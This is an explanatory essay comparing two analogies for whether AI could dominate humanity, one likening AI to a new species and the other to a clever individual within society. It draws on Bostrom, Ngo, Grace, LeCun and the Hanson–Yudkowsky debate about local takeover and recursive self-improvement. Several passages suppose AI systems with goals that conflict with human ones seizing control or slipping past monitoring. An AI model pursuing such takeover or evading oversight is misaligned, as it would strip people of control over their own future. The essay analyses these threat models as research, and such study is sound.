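# Is AI more like one person in a society or like a new species? Two comparisons for AI dominance

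## The two comparisons and what each predicts

Artificial intelligence (AI) is software that does work that would otherwise require human thought. Much of the worry about it concerns whether AI systems could one day control the world in place of humans. This has never happened before, so people who write about it reason from history, and they often use one of two comparisons. One is the rise of Homo sapiens, a species of ape that now controls where most other large animals can live. The other is human society, which has always included very clever people but has never been ruled entirely by one of them.

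People who compare AI to a new species argue that it will relate to humans as humans relate to other animals. People who compare it to an individual argue that an AI system will be like one person in human society, dependent on other people and held in check by them.

Both comparisons concern dominance, which is the ability of one agent or group to settle what happens to others, regardless of what those others want. A strict definition helps because "control" and "power" are vague words in this debate, as Katja Grace of AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, points out in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022). ("X-risk" is short for existential risk, a threat to humanity's survival or long-term future.) A popular novelist has influence but not dominance, because her readers can put the book down. Dominance also doesn't require killing anyone. Gorillas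 are still alive, but humans decide whether their forest stays standing, and humans remain dominant even if they choose to protect it.

### The species comparison

The idea is older than computers. In Samuel Butler's novel *Erewhon* (1872), people who want to ban machinery argue that humans will eventually rank at least as far below machines as animals now rank below humans. Alan Turing cited the book in a 1951 lecture when he said that people should expect machines to take control at some stage. Stuart Russell recounts this history in *Human Compatible* (2019) before presenting his own version of the idea.

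The comparison with gorillas comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. His book *Superintelligence* (2014) opens by saying that other animals have stronger muscles and sharper claws, but humans owe their position to their cleverer brains. The fate of gorillas now depends more on humans than on gorillas, and Bostrom argues that human fate would depend on machines in the same way if they came to surpass human brains in general intelligence. He calls the original human advantage modest, but says it led to language, technology and complex social organisation, with each generation building on the one before. He also notes that humans, unlike gorillas, have the first move, because they get to design the machine.

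Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, named this worry the gorilla problem. Around ten million years ago, the ancestors of modern gorillas accidentally started the lineage that led to humans, and gorillas now have, he writes, "essentially no future beyond that which we deign to allow". He defines the problem as the question of "whether humans can maintain their supremacy and autonomy" in a world that includes substantially more intelligent machines, which leaves open the possibility that they can. A few pages later, he says more bluntly that when a person and a superintelligent machine have conflicting goals, the machine gets its way.

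Grace and Nathan Young (2024), in *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk*, set the reasoning out in numbered steps, which come to this:

1. Humans dominate other animals mainly because humans think and coordinate better.
2. So if another "species" turns up that is better than humans at these things, it will dominate humans in the same way.
3. AI will in effect be such a species.
4. Therefore AI will dominate humans.

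The argument depends most on step 2, which follows from step 1 only if whatever gave humans dominance over gorillas would also give AI dominance over humans. That may not hold, because humans have seen AI coming and own the buildings it runs in, and gorillas had no such advantages over humans. The word "species" in step 3 is a separate problem. Gorillas face one human species, but AI systems are made by rival companies and states, and calling them all one species assumes that they would act together, which no one has shown.

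Defenders of the argument mostly know this. In the first essay of his series *Otherness and control in the age of AGI*, Joe Carlsmith (2024) reduces the argument to one premise, that AGIs would be like a second advanced species more powerful than humans, and one conclusion, "That's scary." (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do roughly the whole range of mental work that humans can.) He calls this "very far from airtight logic" but likes it as an intuition pump, a picture that makes a conclusion easy to feel. That seems to be the right way to treat the short version of the argument.

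The longer version comes from Richard Ngo, a researcher on AI safety who named it the "second species" argument. Ngo (2020), in *AGI safety from first principles*, worries that humanity could end up as only the second most powerful "species" on Earth, and he does not rest this on the gorillas alone. He defends four claims, and says that without a concerted effort to prevent it there is a significant chance of all four coming true:

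1. People will build AIs much more intelligent than humans.
2. Those AIs will be autonomous agents that pursue large-scale goals.
3. Their goals will conflict with human ones.
4. The development of such AIs will lead to them gaining control of humanity's future.

The second and third claims address what the newcomer wants, which the gorilla comparison alone leaves out. Ngo notes in his conclusion that humans owe their success to a relentless drive to survive and thrive as well as to intelligence. Taking each claim as conditional on those before it, he is most confident in the first, then the fourth, then the third, and least in the second. He also says the fourth depends on circumstances that have no counterpart in the gorillas' story: how fast AI develops, how transparent the systems are, how tightly people constrain them in use, and how well humans cooperate.

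### The individual comparison

Grace begins the case against the species comparison by contrasting two people. Alice, a genius in the Stone Age, might struggle all day to get a pot of water, while Bob, an average twenty-first-century American, can have drinks brought to him from across the oceans. Bob's power comes mostly from cumulative culture, which is the knowledge and tools that build up over generations because people learn from one another, and from the banks and communication networks that let strangers work together. His own brain contributes little. Grace adds that among people who share a society, geniuses live much as everyone else does.

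She does not number her steps, but they go roughly like this:

1. Human society contains people of very unequal intelligence, and the cleverest do not rule it.
2. This is because most of what any person can do comes from other people, living and dead, and only a little from that person's own intellect.
3. An AI system somewhat cleverer than any person would work inside the same society and draw on the same sources of power.
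4. Therefore it would do about as well as a very clever person does, which falls far short of ruling.

This argument depends on step 2. The species comparison makes it natural to imagine that a machine twice as clever as any human would have technology twice as good as everyone else's. Grace thinks this confuses what a person does with what a society does. One person adds almost nothing to the stock of technology, and a machine twice as clever would still add almost nothing, so it could only buy a larger share of what society already makes. Even that share depends on terms that other people set. A person's power varies enormously with whether anyone employs, pays or listens to them, and humans could decline to do any of this for an AI.

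In the fairly dull world she pictures, AI systems do impressive work, each contributing more to technology than the best human geniuses but less than society as a whole. Many buyers use the work and pay the systems' human owners. No system keeps its inventions to itself, for much the same reason that no household tries to build its own economy when it could take a job.

Grace limits her conclusion to systems somewhat more capable than the most capable human, and has little to say about a machine a thousand times as capable. Her best guess is that AI systems would be better than people at absorbing humanity's stored knowledge and at coordinating, the two abilities she credits for human success. She accepts that such systems might take power in the long run, but doubts that a small number of them would do it quickly.

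Yann LeCun, a pioneer of modern AI who was then Meta's chief AI scientist, uses the same comparison to make a different point. Asked why he found existential risk from AI preposterous, he replied that intelligence does not bring a wish to take control, even among humans, and that on the international scene "it's not the smartest among us who are the chiefs" (Billy Perrigo, *Scrutinizing Meta's Top AI Scientist*, 2024). In *Don't Fear the Terminator* (2019), he traced that wish to a survival instinct that animals evolved and that AI would lack because it never had to evolve.

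Grace argues that clever people can't take over, while LeCun argues that they don't want to. The difference matters because the two positions fail in different ways. Perrigo, who was interviewing LeCun, objected that the people who end up in power are the ones with the urge to dominate. LeCun answered that the urge has no correlation with intelligence. That may be true and still not help his case much. If the urge varies from one system to the next, a thousand systems without it offer no protection against one that has it. The danger then depends on how much power that one system could get, which is Grace's subject rather than LeCun's.

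LeCun denies the second claim on Ngo's list, about large-scale goals, and Grace doubts the fourth, about control. Ngo was least sure of the second claim and fairly sure of the fourth.

### How one case supports several forecasts

Both arguments put AI into a reference class, a set of past cases that someone treats as similar enough to a new case to use in predicting it. One problem with this method is that everything belongs to many reference classes.

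A baker who has run a busy shop for ten years wants a loan to open a second one beside the railway station, and the bank wants to know whether the new shop will still be open in three years. If the loan officer classes it as a new food business, its chance of survival is 50 per cent, but if he classes it as the second branch of a profitable shop, the chance is perhaps 90 per cent. He could also look up the unit and find that its last four tenants all sold food and all shut within a year, which would put the chance close to zero. These figures are invented, but it is common for different classes to give such different estimates.

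All three descriptions of the shop are true, and collecting more statistics within each class would only make the three answers more precise. Finding out why the earlier tenants failed would help. If they failed because commuters leave the station by the other exit, the baker will fail too, despite her ten good years. But if the four tenants just made bad sandwiches, the unit's record is no guide to how she will do. A reference class is a good basis for prediction when whatever caused the old outcomes is also present in the new case.

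AI has at least as many possible classes as the bakery. Grace offers corporations as a third. They pursue goals that do not match human welfare very well and do things far beyond any individual's abilities, but people do not generally regard them as a threat to the species. Grace and Young suggest a fourth, the advisers of a child monarch such as Henry VI of England. The child has all the official power but may still find it hard to act in his own interests, because his advisers are so much more competent.

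That last case is a problem for the individual comparison. Everyone in it is human and lives in an ordinary society, with laws and mutual dependence, yet the cleverer side may well end up in charge. LeCun's favourite cases point the other way. In a social media post that The Decoder covered in *Apex species humans remain in control as AI gets smarter*, he observed that the smartest person in a company does not automatically become the boss. The individual comparison, too, therefore covers more than one reference class, and its forecast depends on which people one has in mind and how much cleverer some are than others.

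### What the comparisons disagree about

The comparisons concern who ends up in control, but people also disagree about how AI would gain power. In a local takeover, one AI system, with at most a small team, quickly becomes more powerful than the rest of the world combined. In distributed growth, AI progress is spread over many developers and users who copy and trade with one another, so none pulls far ahead. In a 2008 debate, later published as Hanson and Yudkowsky's *AI-Foom Debate* (2013), the economist Robin Hanson expected something like distributed growth, while the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky expected something like a local takeover.

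The species comparison is only loosely tied to local takeover, and the individual comparison is only loosely tied to distributed growth. Humans came to dominate gorillas without any one human first overpowering all other humans, so a person could expect distributed growth and still expect humans to end up in the gorillas' position. Grace's argument counts most directly against local takeover, and less strongly against a slow shift of power to AI systems in general.

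Somebody who wants to choose between the comparisons, as the loan officer had to choose between his three classes, needs answers to four questions.

1. Why did the winner win? Bostrom's short answer is cleverer brains. Grace and Young's premise adds coordination, and Grace gives most of the credit to knowledge that people share and save up. The simplest answer has an obvious difficulty, which Grace and Young note: elephants are much more intelligent than beetles and do not seem to have dominated them. The true answer determines what an AI system would need to have before the human precedent applied to it.

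2. Do advantages spread? Gorillas could not copy the spear. A human firm with a new product can expect competitors to imitate it, license it or steal it. This passing of an innovation from its inventor to others is called spillover. The species comparison assumes almost none between the stronger party and the weaker, and the individual comparison assumes a lot. For AI one has to ask twice, once about rival developers and once about whether ordinary people would get the benefit of what the machines work out.

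3. Do the parties need one another? Humans can do without gorillas entirely. A genius cannot do without farmers and electricians, and has to offer them something in return. AI systems at present run on hardware that people build, power and repair. How long that will last, and how much bargaining power it gives to people in the meantime, is a matter on which the two comparisons take opposite sides without arguing for either.

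4. What counts as one agent? In the species comparison all AI systems together face all humans together. In the individual comparison one system faces everyone else, other AI systems included. Someone who says that no AI system will ever rule the world and someone who says that AI will rule it could therefore both be right. Whether they are depends partly on how far many separate systems, or many copies of one system, would act as a single party.

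## How the choice of comparison divided Hanson and Yudkowsky

In 2008 Hanson and Yudkowsky wrote for the same blog, *Overcoming Bias*, and they agreed about a good deal. Both thought that machine intelligence would have a larger impact than almost anything before it, that it would probably arrive within a century, and that some people should already be working on how to make it friendly. They disagreed most about one event, in which a single AI written by hand goes suddenly, and without warning, from almost powerless to overwhelmingly powerful. In Hanson and Yudkowsky's exchange, Hanson put the chance of this below 1 per cent and guessed that Yudkowsky put it above 10 per cent. Yudkowsky answered that post without giving a number of his own. (Hanson specified "written by hand" because he expected a different kind of machine to come first, an emulation, which is a computer model of one particular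 person's scanned brain.)

Much of the argument between Hanson and Yudkowsky was about history. Both treated the rise of humans, the case behind the species comparison, as a guide to AI, but they disagreed about which other events belong with it. Hanson grouped it with farming and the Industrial Revolution, whose pioneers did well but did not take over the world. Yudkowsky grouped it with the origin of life, after which the descendants of one self-copying molecule covered the planet.

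### Hanson's growth modes

Hanson took an outside view, which means forecasting from how similar past cases turned out and ignoring the details of the present one. He thought people who imagine the future step by step forget how fast their errors pile up. In his June 2008 blog post *Outside View of Singularity*, he wrote that AI might resemble perhaps four past events: the arrival of animal brains about 600 million years ago, of humans about 2 million years ago, of farming about 10,000 years ago and of industry about 200 years ago. He argued that after each event, growth settled at a new and much faster rate. He calls each of these long periods of roughly steady doubling a growth mode.

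Hanson had worked on long-term economic growth for a decade. In *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (2000), he fitted three exponential growth modes to two million years of estimated world product, the total value of everything people produce. He gave rounder figures in a 2008 IEEE Spectrum article, *Economics Of The Singularity*.

| Growth mode | World economy doubled every | Number of doublings | Speed-up over the mode before |
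|---|---|---|---|
| Foraging | 250,000 years | 9 | |
| Farming | 900 years | 7 | about 250 times |
| Industry | 15 years | 10 (by 2008) | about 60 times |

If another switch of this kind came, growth would speed up by 60 to 250 times, and Hanson wrote that the economy would then double every week to every month. Dividing his 15-year doubling time by 250 and by 60 gives a slower range of about three weeks to three months, which is still far faster than today. He also thought the switch might be due, since the economy had already doubled more times under industry than it did under foraging or farming.

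Hanson expected machines that can do human work to speed up economic growth, because the economy is always short of human time. Firms could build such workers much faster than parents can raise children, and each one would cost less as computers got cheaper. He forecast faster growth than almost any other economist would, and he thought the whole economy would share in it.

That last part came from a second trend. Whoever adopts a new growth mode first gains an advantage, but Hanson thought the advantage had shrunk with each transition. Our form of life seems to have wiped out every trace of any rival form, whereas the first farmers and the first industrialists left plenty of competitors standing. He gave three reasons for the decline:

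1. Fewer generations now pass during each doubling of the economy, so a head start that lasts a fixed share of a doubling gives the leaders fewer generations in which to pull away.
2. People share information better than separate lineages can, so a new idea can spread without its first holders having to displace everyone else.
3. People depend on one another across larger areas, so a small group finds it harder to displace the rest.

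Hanson used Britain as his example of interdependence. Britain started the Industrial Revolution but did not gain much on the rest of Western Europe, while Western Europe gained a good deal on outsiders. He concluded that the next transition would bring moderate inequality and nothing like "a basement AI taking over the world". He returned to interdependence later in the debate, in a post called "Dreams of Autarky".

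Hanson's argument about generations does not apply well to AI. If a human generation lasts 25 years, the foraging economy took 10,000 generations to double, the farming economy took 36, and the industrial economy took less than one. But a computer can copy a program in, say, an hour. Even if the economy doubled every month, that would allow 720 generations of copies per doubling, far more than farmers had. Hanson admitted that this argument was sensitive to generation times and called the other two trends robust, so his case for AI rests on shared information and interdependence.

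Hanson's own statistics raise the question of whether AIs and humans would depend on each other. In his 2000 paper, he found that farming substituted for hunting but industry complemented farming, and he took this to be why the industrial transition was smoother. Factories needed the food that farmers grew, while farmers did not need hunters. An AI that could do every human job would substitute for human workers, so its relationship to them would be more like that of farmers to hunters than that of factories to farmers. In the *IEEE Spectrum* article, Hanson accepts that wages could fall too low to live on if machines took over every task, but he expects people who own property or businesses to live well anyway.

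The growth figures are also less certain than they look in a table. Nobody can measure what foragers produced, so Hanson revised a series by the economist Brad DeLong, who had joined modern estimates of output to much older estimates of population. The doubling time of 250,000 years comes from two numbers, about 10,000 protohumans at the start of the period and about 4 million humans at the end. The average would be the same if foragers had stagnated for a million years and then surged. Hanson acknowledges that he assumes steady growth in that era and that anything before it is very speculative. This leaves two transitions with reasonable evidence behind them, which is too few to test a trend because a line can be drawn through any two points.

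Other researchers describe the same history with one smooth curve, on which growth speeds up as the economy gets larger. On that view, the Industrial Revolution was part of an older acceleration, and there is no series of separate transitions that AI could continue. The early data are too rough to rule this out. A smooth curve wouldn't help Yudkowsky much, though, because total world output doesn't show who got the gains.

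### The company that improves its own tools

Hanson opened the November debate with an imaginary firm called UberTool. The firm has found a set of tools useful for improving one another, so it improves the first, uses that to improve the second, and repeats the cycle. It keeps its main improvements to itself until its costs are so low that it can enter and dominate most industries. Hanson asked what it would take to convince an investor that the plan had even a tiny chance of succeeding.

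He then offered the real case of Douglas Engelbart, an American computer engineer who saw in 1962 that computers could help people build better computer tools. Engelbart ran a skilled team on that principle for years. In 1968 the team showed a thousand professionals in San Francisco the first mouse they had ever seen, along with hypertext and video conferencing. If a small group with better tools could get far ahead of everyone else, this one should have come close. But Engelbart lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and the team broke up. Hanson did not think the team had missed some crucial insight. He said most tools also need thousands of small insights, which usually come from a large community of people who build and use them.

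Engelbart's team is the closest Hanson's evidence comes to the individual comparison, because it was a few brilliant people inside a society that knew more than they did. But it is only one case, and Engelbart's tools never changed how anyone's brain worked. Yudkowsky called the analogy between the mouse and a self-improving AI "flabbergasting". He asked what Hanson thought distinguished Engelbart from the two previous times something had taken over the world, and added that he didn't mean farming or industry. He had already complained that on Hanson's list "'farming' sets too low a standard".

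They agreed more easily on what lets a winner pull ahead in general. Hanson listed fifteen factors, among them how much rivals can learn from one another, how much they need each other's products, and whether quality depends on a few big design choices or many small ones. Yudkowsky accepted them all and added some of his own, but the one he cared about was "recursivity", the speed at which a competitor's output becomes an input to its own improvement. He thought this explained much of why human brains took over and Engelbart did not. Hanson replied that he wasn't sure he understood the idea.

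### Yudkowsky's two takeovers

Yudkowsky's first example of a takeover was the origin of life. For billions of years before it, he wrote, the universe produced things at random and kept no record of what worked. A star that burned unusually long did not make later stars more likely to do so. Then, perhaps in a tidal pool, a molecule formed that copied itself. Some copies contained errors, and a few of those errors made better copiers. The better copiers became common and made errors of their own. This was the first search that built on its earlier results. No other search was under way, so the molecule had no competitors to trade with or to copy its improvements.

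Hanson said he could not imagine that Yudkowsky really thought they disagreed about anything important in this story. They accepted the same facts but drew different lessons from them. Yudkowsky took the origin of life as proof that an event can break with every earlier trend, so that nobody could have forecast it by comparing it with past events.

The second takeover came with the human brain. Evolution needs hundreds of generations to produce a change, while a programmer can design a machine with a hundred interlocking parts in an afternoon. Other animals have brains too, but what a cat learns is lost when it dies. Humans pass their skills on through language and writing, so their inventions accumulate.

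Yudkowsky then argued that AI would break a pattern that had held since the first replicator, in which the products of an improving process almost never change the process itself. He called such a process a protected level. Natural selection produced better amoebas, but they did not improve natural selection. Human brains produced science and technology, but nobody has used them to redesign the brain, which still has the same main parts it had when farming began. Sex was a rare exception, since it is a product of evolution that changed how evolution works. An AI able to understand and rewrite its own program would have no protected level, and each improvement could make it better at finding the next one.

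He gave the example of a labourer pushing a wheelbarrow. At a constant speed, the distance covered grows linearly. If the speed instead grew in proportion to the distance already covered, the distance would grow exponentially.

Human progress is already faster than linear, so the calculation for AI has to be slightly different. Let *y* be the stock of knowledge, and suppose researchers of fixed ability add to it in proportion to what they already know. Then d*y*/d*t* = *y*, and knowledge doubles at regular intervals. If the researchers' ability also grows in proportion to *y*, the equation becomes d*y*/d*t* = *y*², and if *y* is 1 at time 0, it reaches infinity at time 1. No real process could do that, but it shows how a change in the causes that looks small can make an extrapolation badly wrong. If each discovery also gets harder in proportion to *y*, the two effects cancel and knowledge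 doubles at regular intervals again.

Yudkowsky answered this objection by arguing that evolution had put roughly constant pressure on our ancestors and had not needed exponentially more time for each further gain in intelligence. That is some evidence, but it comes from a blind process acting on one lineage of apes, and it may not show how hard AI research gets for an AI. He expected a self-improving AI either to stall, if it was too weak to improve itself usefully, or to take off very fast, but he said such analogies were good for qualitative predictions at best.

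Hanson tried to test the theory against the history of growth. If changes to whatever does the improving matter most, he reasoned, the largest jumps in growth should coincide with the arrival of natural selection and human culture, and the next largest with cells, sex, writing and science. He found little sign of this. Farming and industry appear to have raised growth by about as much as the arrival of humans did. Writing appeared around the same time as farming, but few people could write, and what they wrote did not help anyone grow food.

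Yudkowsky replied that growth was the wrong thing to measure. In his example, a new breed of wolf hunts 20 per cent better but burns 10 per cent more energy. If the supply of prey is fixed, the new wolves replace the old ones and the wolf population falls, even though evolution has improved the design.

The reply is good and weakens Hanson's test, but it also leaves Yudkowsky's theory with less support. Hanson had already asked why anyone should expect a future change of this kind to cause a speed-up if past ones had no clear link to past speed-ups. He added that he couldn't imagine having much confidence in ideas unconnected to the historical record or any other data. Yudkowsky answered that it depended on how much he tried to predict with them. Predicting a growth rate would require a close fit to history, but he wanted to ask only obvious questions, such as whether an AI's improvement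 would fall within the narrow range that permits a smooth takeoff. It isn't clear that this question is easy to answer, or that the range is narrow.

### Which resemblances count

By this stage Hanson and Yudkowsky were arguing about method. In his post "The Weak Inside View", Yudkowsky accepted that the outside view works well for some problems. If software projects usually run late, a manager should expect the next one to run late too, however good the plan looks. An engineer can calculate a rocket's path to the moon from physics, without a record of earlier moon rockets. Yudkowsky thought neither approach works for AI, because it is too new to have a class of similar cases and too poorly understood for exact calculation. He concluded that the best anyone can do is look at the causes and draw loose conclusions where the evidence strongly favors one side.

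Yudkowsky used the example of Moore's law, the long-running tendency of computing power to double every couple of years. Human engineers produced that trend, and their brains ran at the same speed throughout. If minds that think a million times faster replaced the engineers, he would expect progress to speed up, regardless of the past trend. He wrote that he would be "downright indignant" if it slowed down.

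Hanson answered the next day with "Abstraction, Not Analogy". He objected to the idea that Yudkowsky was looking at deep causes while he himself looked at surface resemblances. Someone carrying a hammer, he said, needs to know its weight and volume, someone hanging it on a wall cares about its colour and texture, and someone caught in a thunderstorm should notice that it is long and conducts electricity. Which features matter depends on the purpose, and none is deep or shallow in itself. Yudkowsky's scenario was a sudden speed-up in growth, and economists had spent decades working out which features matter for growth, so Hanson used the ones they had identified. Yudkowsky was relying on concepts he had mostly worked out himself and that few others had applied to anything.

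Yudkowsky replied that people need some idea of the causes before they can choose which features to compare. One can predict that hemlock will kill Socrates from the fact that it killed other people, or from knowing how it affects the junction between nerve and muscle. The second method works even if nobody has ever drunk hemlock. He also complained that calling brains, farming, industry and AI all "singularities" came close to assuming Hanson's conclusion from the start.

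Yudkowsky later put this in economic terms, appealing to the Lucas critique in his 2013 technical report "Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics", which he and Hanson include in their volume. In 1976 the economist Robert Lucas warned that a statistical pattern may fail once a government acts on it, because people change their behaviour in response. In the decades after the Second World War, for instance, unemployment tended to be low when inflation was high. But when governments tried to lower unemployment by raising inflation, workers and firms came to expect the inflation, and the trade-off disappeared. Yudkowsky argued that growth trends similarly depend on the human brains behind them, and may fail once something else does the thinking.

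Lucas's critique explains how an old trend can break, but it doesn't predict which way the new trend will go. It would apply equally to a forecast that AI will repeat the rise of humans, since that forecast also assumes that a result of one set of causes will follow from another. Hanson's position relied more on causal reasoning than the quarrel suggested, because his reasons for the shrinking advantage of first movers are claims about causes. Each can be checked separately against what is known about AI.

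### How much weight each class gets

Some invented numbers show what the disagreement amounts to. Suppose that if AI belongs with the rise of Homo sapiens, the chance of a local takeover is 50 per cent, and that if it belongs with individuals in human society, the chance is 0.1 per cent. Somebody who is unsure can give the species class a weight *w* and the individual class the rest:

chance of takeover = *w* × 50% + (1 − *w*) × 0.1%

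In this example, reaching a total of 1 per cent, Hanson's upper limit, requires a weight of about 2 per cent on the species class. Reaching 10 per cent, the lower limit Hanson ascribed to Yudkowsky, requires about 20 per cent. A person could therefore hold the more alarming view and still think AI four times as likely to belong with the individuals as with the species.

The weights depend heavily on the 50 per cent figure. Humans overcame gorillas slowly and as a population, so someone might argue that the species class implies only a 10 per cent chance that one AI suddenly overpowers everyone. Yudkowsky would then have to put all his weight on the species class to reach 10 per cent, while Hanson could put 9 per cent on it and stay at his limit. People who argue about whether AI is "like a new species" may really disagree about what would follow if it were.

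When Yudkowsky asked Hanson how surprised he would be if the growth series didn't continue, Hanson put the chance of that at between a quarter and a half. To keep the overall chance of a sudden takeover below 1 per cent, he must therefore have thought one unlikely even if the series broke. If the chance of a break is a quarter, the chance of a takeover after it has to be under 4 per cent, and if it is a half, under 2 per cent. The growth series cannot justify that confidence, because these are the cases in which it has failed.

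The baker's loan officer faced the same difficulty, which philosophers call the reference class problem. Alan Hájek argues in "The Reference Class Problem is Your Problem Too" (2007) that it affects accounts that define probability as a frequency and also the other main accounts, including those that treat a probability as a degree of belief. His remedy is to treat conditional probabilities as basic. We can then ask how likely a takeover is given that AI belongs to a particular kind, but we shouldn't expect a single probability that is independent of how we classify AI.

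This clarifies the disagreement but doesn't resolve it. Even if Hanson and Yudkowsky accepted each other's conditional estimates, they would still need to settle how much weight to give each comparison before they could decide whether to worry.

Yudkowsky gave a partial answer in the dialogue *The Outside View's Domain*. Someone who has watched many people sleep can be fairly confident that the next person will sleep for about eight hours, but should be less confident about a cat. The more a new case differs from past ones, the less we can infer from them. One speaker objects that every software manager will claim their project is unlike all others and so ignore the record of late projects. The other replies that such managers are fools and nothing can be done about it. He may be right, but his reply gives managers no way to tell whether their own project really is different.

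Causal argument can still shift the weights when it leads to predictions that people can check. Hanson's class gains weight if rival developers match each advance within months. Yudkowsky's gains weight if each improvement in one company's AI makes the next come faster while competitors fall behind. Neither man had such evidence in 2008. Hanson's growth figures left out the mechanism, and Yudkowsky had no figures to support the mechanism he proposed. It was therefore hard to justify favouring either comparison with confidence, although Hanson was right that the person predicting the more unusual event owed the fuller argument.

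### After 2008

Hanson returned to the subject in his 2016 book *The Age of Em*, about a society of brain emulations. *Hanson on intelligence explosion, from Age of Em* (Muehlhauser, 2016) reproduces the relevant passage. In it, Hanson describes a small team that finds a big innovation in AI design, keeps it secret, and becomes better at innovation or theft than the rest of the world combined, all within days or months. He says this scenario looks "suspiciously like a super-villain comic book plot" and gives fifteen reasons for doubting it.

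The growth series is not among Hanson's fifteen reasons, most of which concern how AI systems, brains and research work. He writes, for example, that the overall design of an AI system has mattered only modestly in sixty years of research, and that a few geniuses do not produce most scientific progress. Three others concern the species comparison. He argues that human brains differ only modestly from those of other primates, and that at first the difference only let humans innovate faster, without directly making them better at anything. He also thinks humans beat the other primates mainly by sharing culture. Hanson gives each reason about a line, and one reader complained that the works he cites don't support nearly as strong a picture. Muehlhauser, who counts Hanson among the best-informed critics of the scenario, agreed.

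By 2019 Hanson was talking mostly about lumpiness, meaning how much of the progress in a field arrives in a few large jumps. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, he said that a sudden takeover was possible but less likely than many people thought. He pointed out that the record performance of railway locomotives has improved fairly smoothly since about 1800, and that the few most cited scientific papers account for a fairly small share of all citations. He accepted that AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human players at the board game Go, was a lump, but said computing had seen lumps like it for seventy years. He also thought human-level AI was at least a century away, perhaps several. He could be badly wrong about that date and still be right that progress comes in small pieces.

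*Contra Hanson on AI Risk* quotes a later forecast in which Hanson named AI as the most likely cause of the next growth mode. He expected the transition to last about a decade, whereas in 2008 he had expected a few years at most. He thought a decade was plenty of time for ordinary software testing to show whether the systems were doing what people wanted.

In 2024 Hanson debated Liron Shapira, who hosts a podcast about AI risk and holds a view close to Yudkowsky's. In *Robin Hanson and Liron Shapira Debate AI X-Risk*, Shapira put his own probability of doom at around 50 per cent and Hanson's at under 1 per cent. The gap resembles the one in 2008, but these estimates are for a different event, since Shapira would count a loss of human control that took decades. According to Shapira's *Robin Hanson AI X-Risk Debate Highlights and Analysis*, Hanson still expected the economy's doubling time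 to fall from 15 years to about two months, and thought AI might be a century off when most other experts said 5 to 20 years.

Shapira explains Hanson's low figure as the product of the probabilities of seven assumptions, all of which would have to hold. If the assumptions are independent and each has a 50 per cent chance, the probability that all seven hold is 0.8 per cent. Shapira objects that they are not independent, because monitoring is much more likely to have failed if an AI has improved itself enormously and has goals that conflict with ours. If two of the assumptions each have a 50 per cent chance, and each of the other five has an 80 per cent chance once those two hold, the probability rises to 8 per cent.

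Hanson was content to wait until AI started replacing workers at a faster rate, but Shapira also doubts that the growth data would give enough warning. He asks what a species of tiger could have done on seeing the Industrial Revolution begin, when it would have needed hundreds of thousands of years to evolve a response. Humans can react faster than tigers can evolve, so the example shows only that a warning is useless if it leaves too little time to act.

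Yudkowsky's position has hardened. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), he and Nate Soares, a colleague at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argue that a superintelligence built with anything like present methods would kill everyone. They are more confident of that outcome than of how it would happen. They also stress that developers grow modern AI systems by training them and do not understand what results. Such systems are very different from both the AI Yudkowsky imagined in 2008, which would know its own source code, and the scanned brains Hanson expected.

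Hanson told AI Impacts in 2019 that he might change his mind if he saw examples of single big innovations that greatly improved a system, or evidence of important differences in design between human brains and those of other primates. He read the research as showing that several modest improvements to the brain had been enough to produce language and culture. Shapira thinks the brain matters much more than that, and is fairly confident that better brains would give apes a better culture.

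## Why Homo sapiens came to dominate other species

In brief, Bostrom attributes human dominance to cleverer brains. Other animals offer a test of this, because they differ greatly in intelligence and have lived alongside one another for millions of years. Elephants have not come to dominate insects, and Grace adds that they have no obviously greater control over the environment than gnats do. *Humans, chimpanzees and other animals*, an online essay, makes the same point about chimpanzees, which are cleverer than leopards but don't decide where leopards live, and leopards sometimes kill them. A larger brain doesn't bring dominance either, since an elephant's brain weighs more than three times as much as a human's.

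So greater intelligence does not generally make a species dominant. Extra intelligence might still bring little power below some threshold and a great deal above it, with humans the only species past it. The essay's author suspects something of this kind, and thinks there may be another such threshold between humans and AI, but has seen no reason to be 90 per cent confident of it. Bostrom's answer survives if the human threshold was a level of individual reasoning, but if it was the ability to pass knowledge on, human dominance came from something no single brain has.

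The timing of human dominance fits knowledge better than brain size as an explanation. A chimpanzee's brain is about 400 cubic centimetres. *Australopithecus*, an ape that walked upright in Africa three million years ago, had a brain of about 450, *Homo erectus* later had about 900, and *Homo sapiens* had roughly the modern average of 1,350 by 300,000 years ago. Farming began only about 12,000 years ago. Brain size hardly changed over that period, so it can't by itself explain why people went from gathering wild seeds to clearing forests for wheat. But skulls show only the brain's size and outline, so a late improvement in its wiring might have left no trace. Humans were also already quite dominant as foragers. They reached every continent except Antarctica before anyone farmed, and they probably helped to wipe out the mammoths.

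### Knowledge that outlives its inventor

Grace compares Alice, a Stone Age genius, with Bob, an average modern American. Alice is cleverer but has far less power. Grace concludes that human-level intelligence without a society behind it achieves "a piece of rope after millions of lifetimes."

Bob also has shops, roads and a bank account, so the contrast doesn't isolate the effect of knowledge. A case from 1861 comes closer. The explorers Robert Burke, William Wills and John King ran out of food at Cooper Creek in the Australian interior, where the Yandruwandha people had lived for generations. The explorers learned that the Yandruwandha ate a fern called nardoo, and began grinding it into flour themselves. But they skipped steps in the local preparation that probably remove an enzyme that destroys vitamin B1, and they grew weaker despite eating plenty of nardoo. Burke and Wills died, and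 King survived because the Yandruwandha took him in. All three explorers had brains as good as their hosts' and access to the same plants.

Joseph Henrich, an anthropologist at Harvard, tells this story in *The Secret of Our Success* (2015). His explanation of human dominance builds on decades of work by Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson, who model culture with the mathematics of evolution. It runs roughly as follows:

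1. Some of our ancestors got better at learning by watching others, which is cheaper and safer than discovering everything by trial and error.
2. Once they copied accurately enough, a good technique outlived the person who found it. Cumulative culture could then begin, and people came to have skills that nobody could have invented in one lifetime.
3. Larger and better-connected groups contained more people who might hit on an improvement and more who would remember it, so their knowledge grew faster.
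4. That knowledge gave people better tools. It also gave them cooking, which does some of the gut's work outside the body and leaves more energy for the brain.
5. There was now a great deal worth learning, so people who learned well from others had more surviving children. Natural selection favoured bigger brains and longer childhoods, which made people better still at learning by watching.

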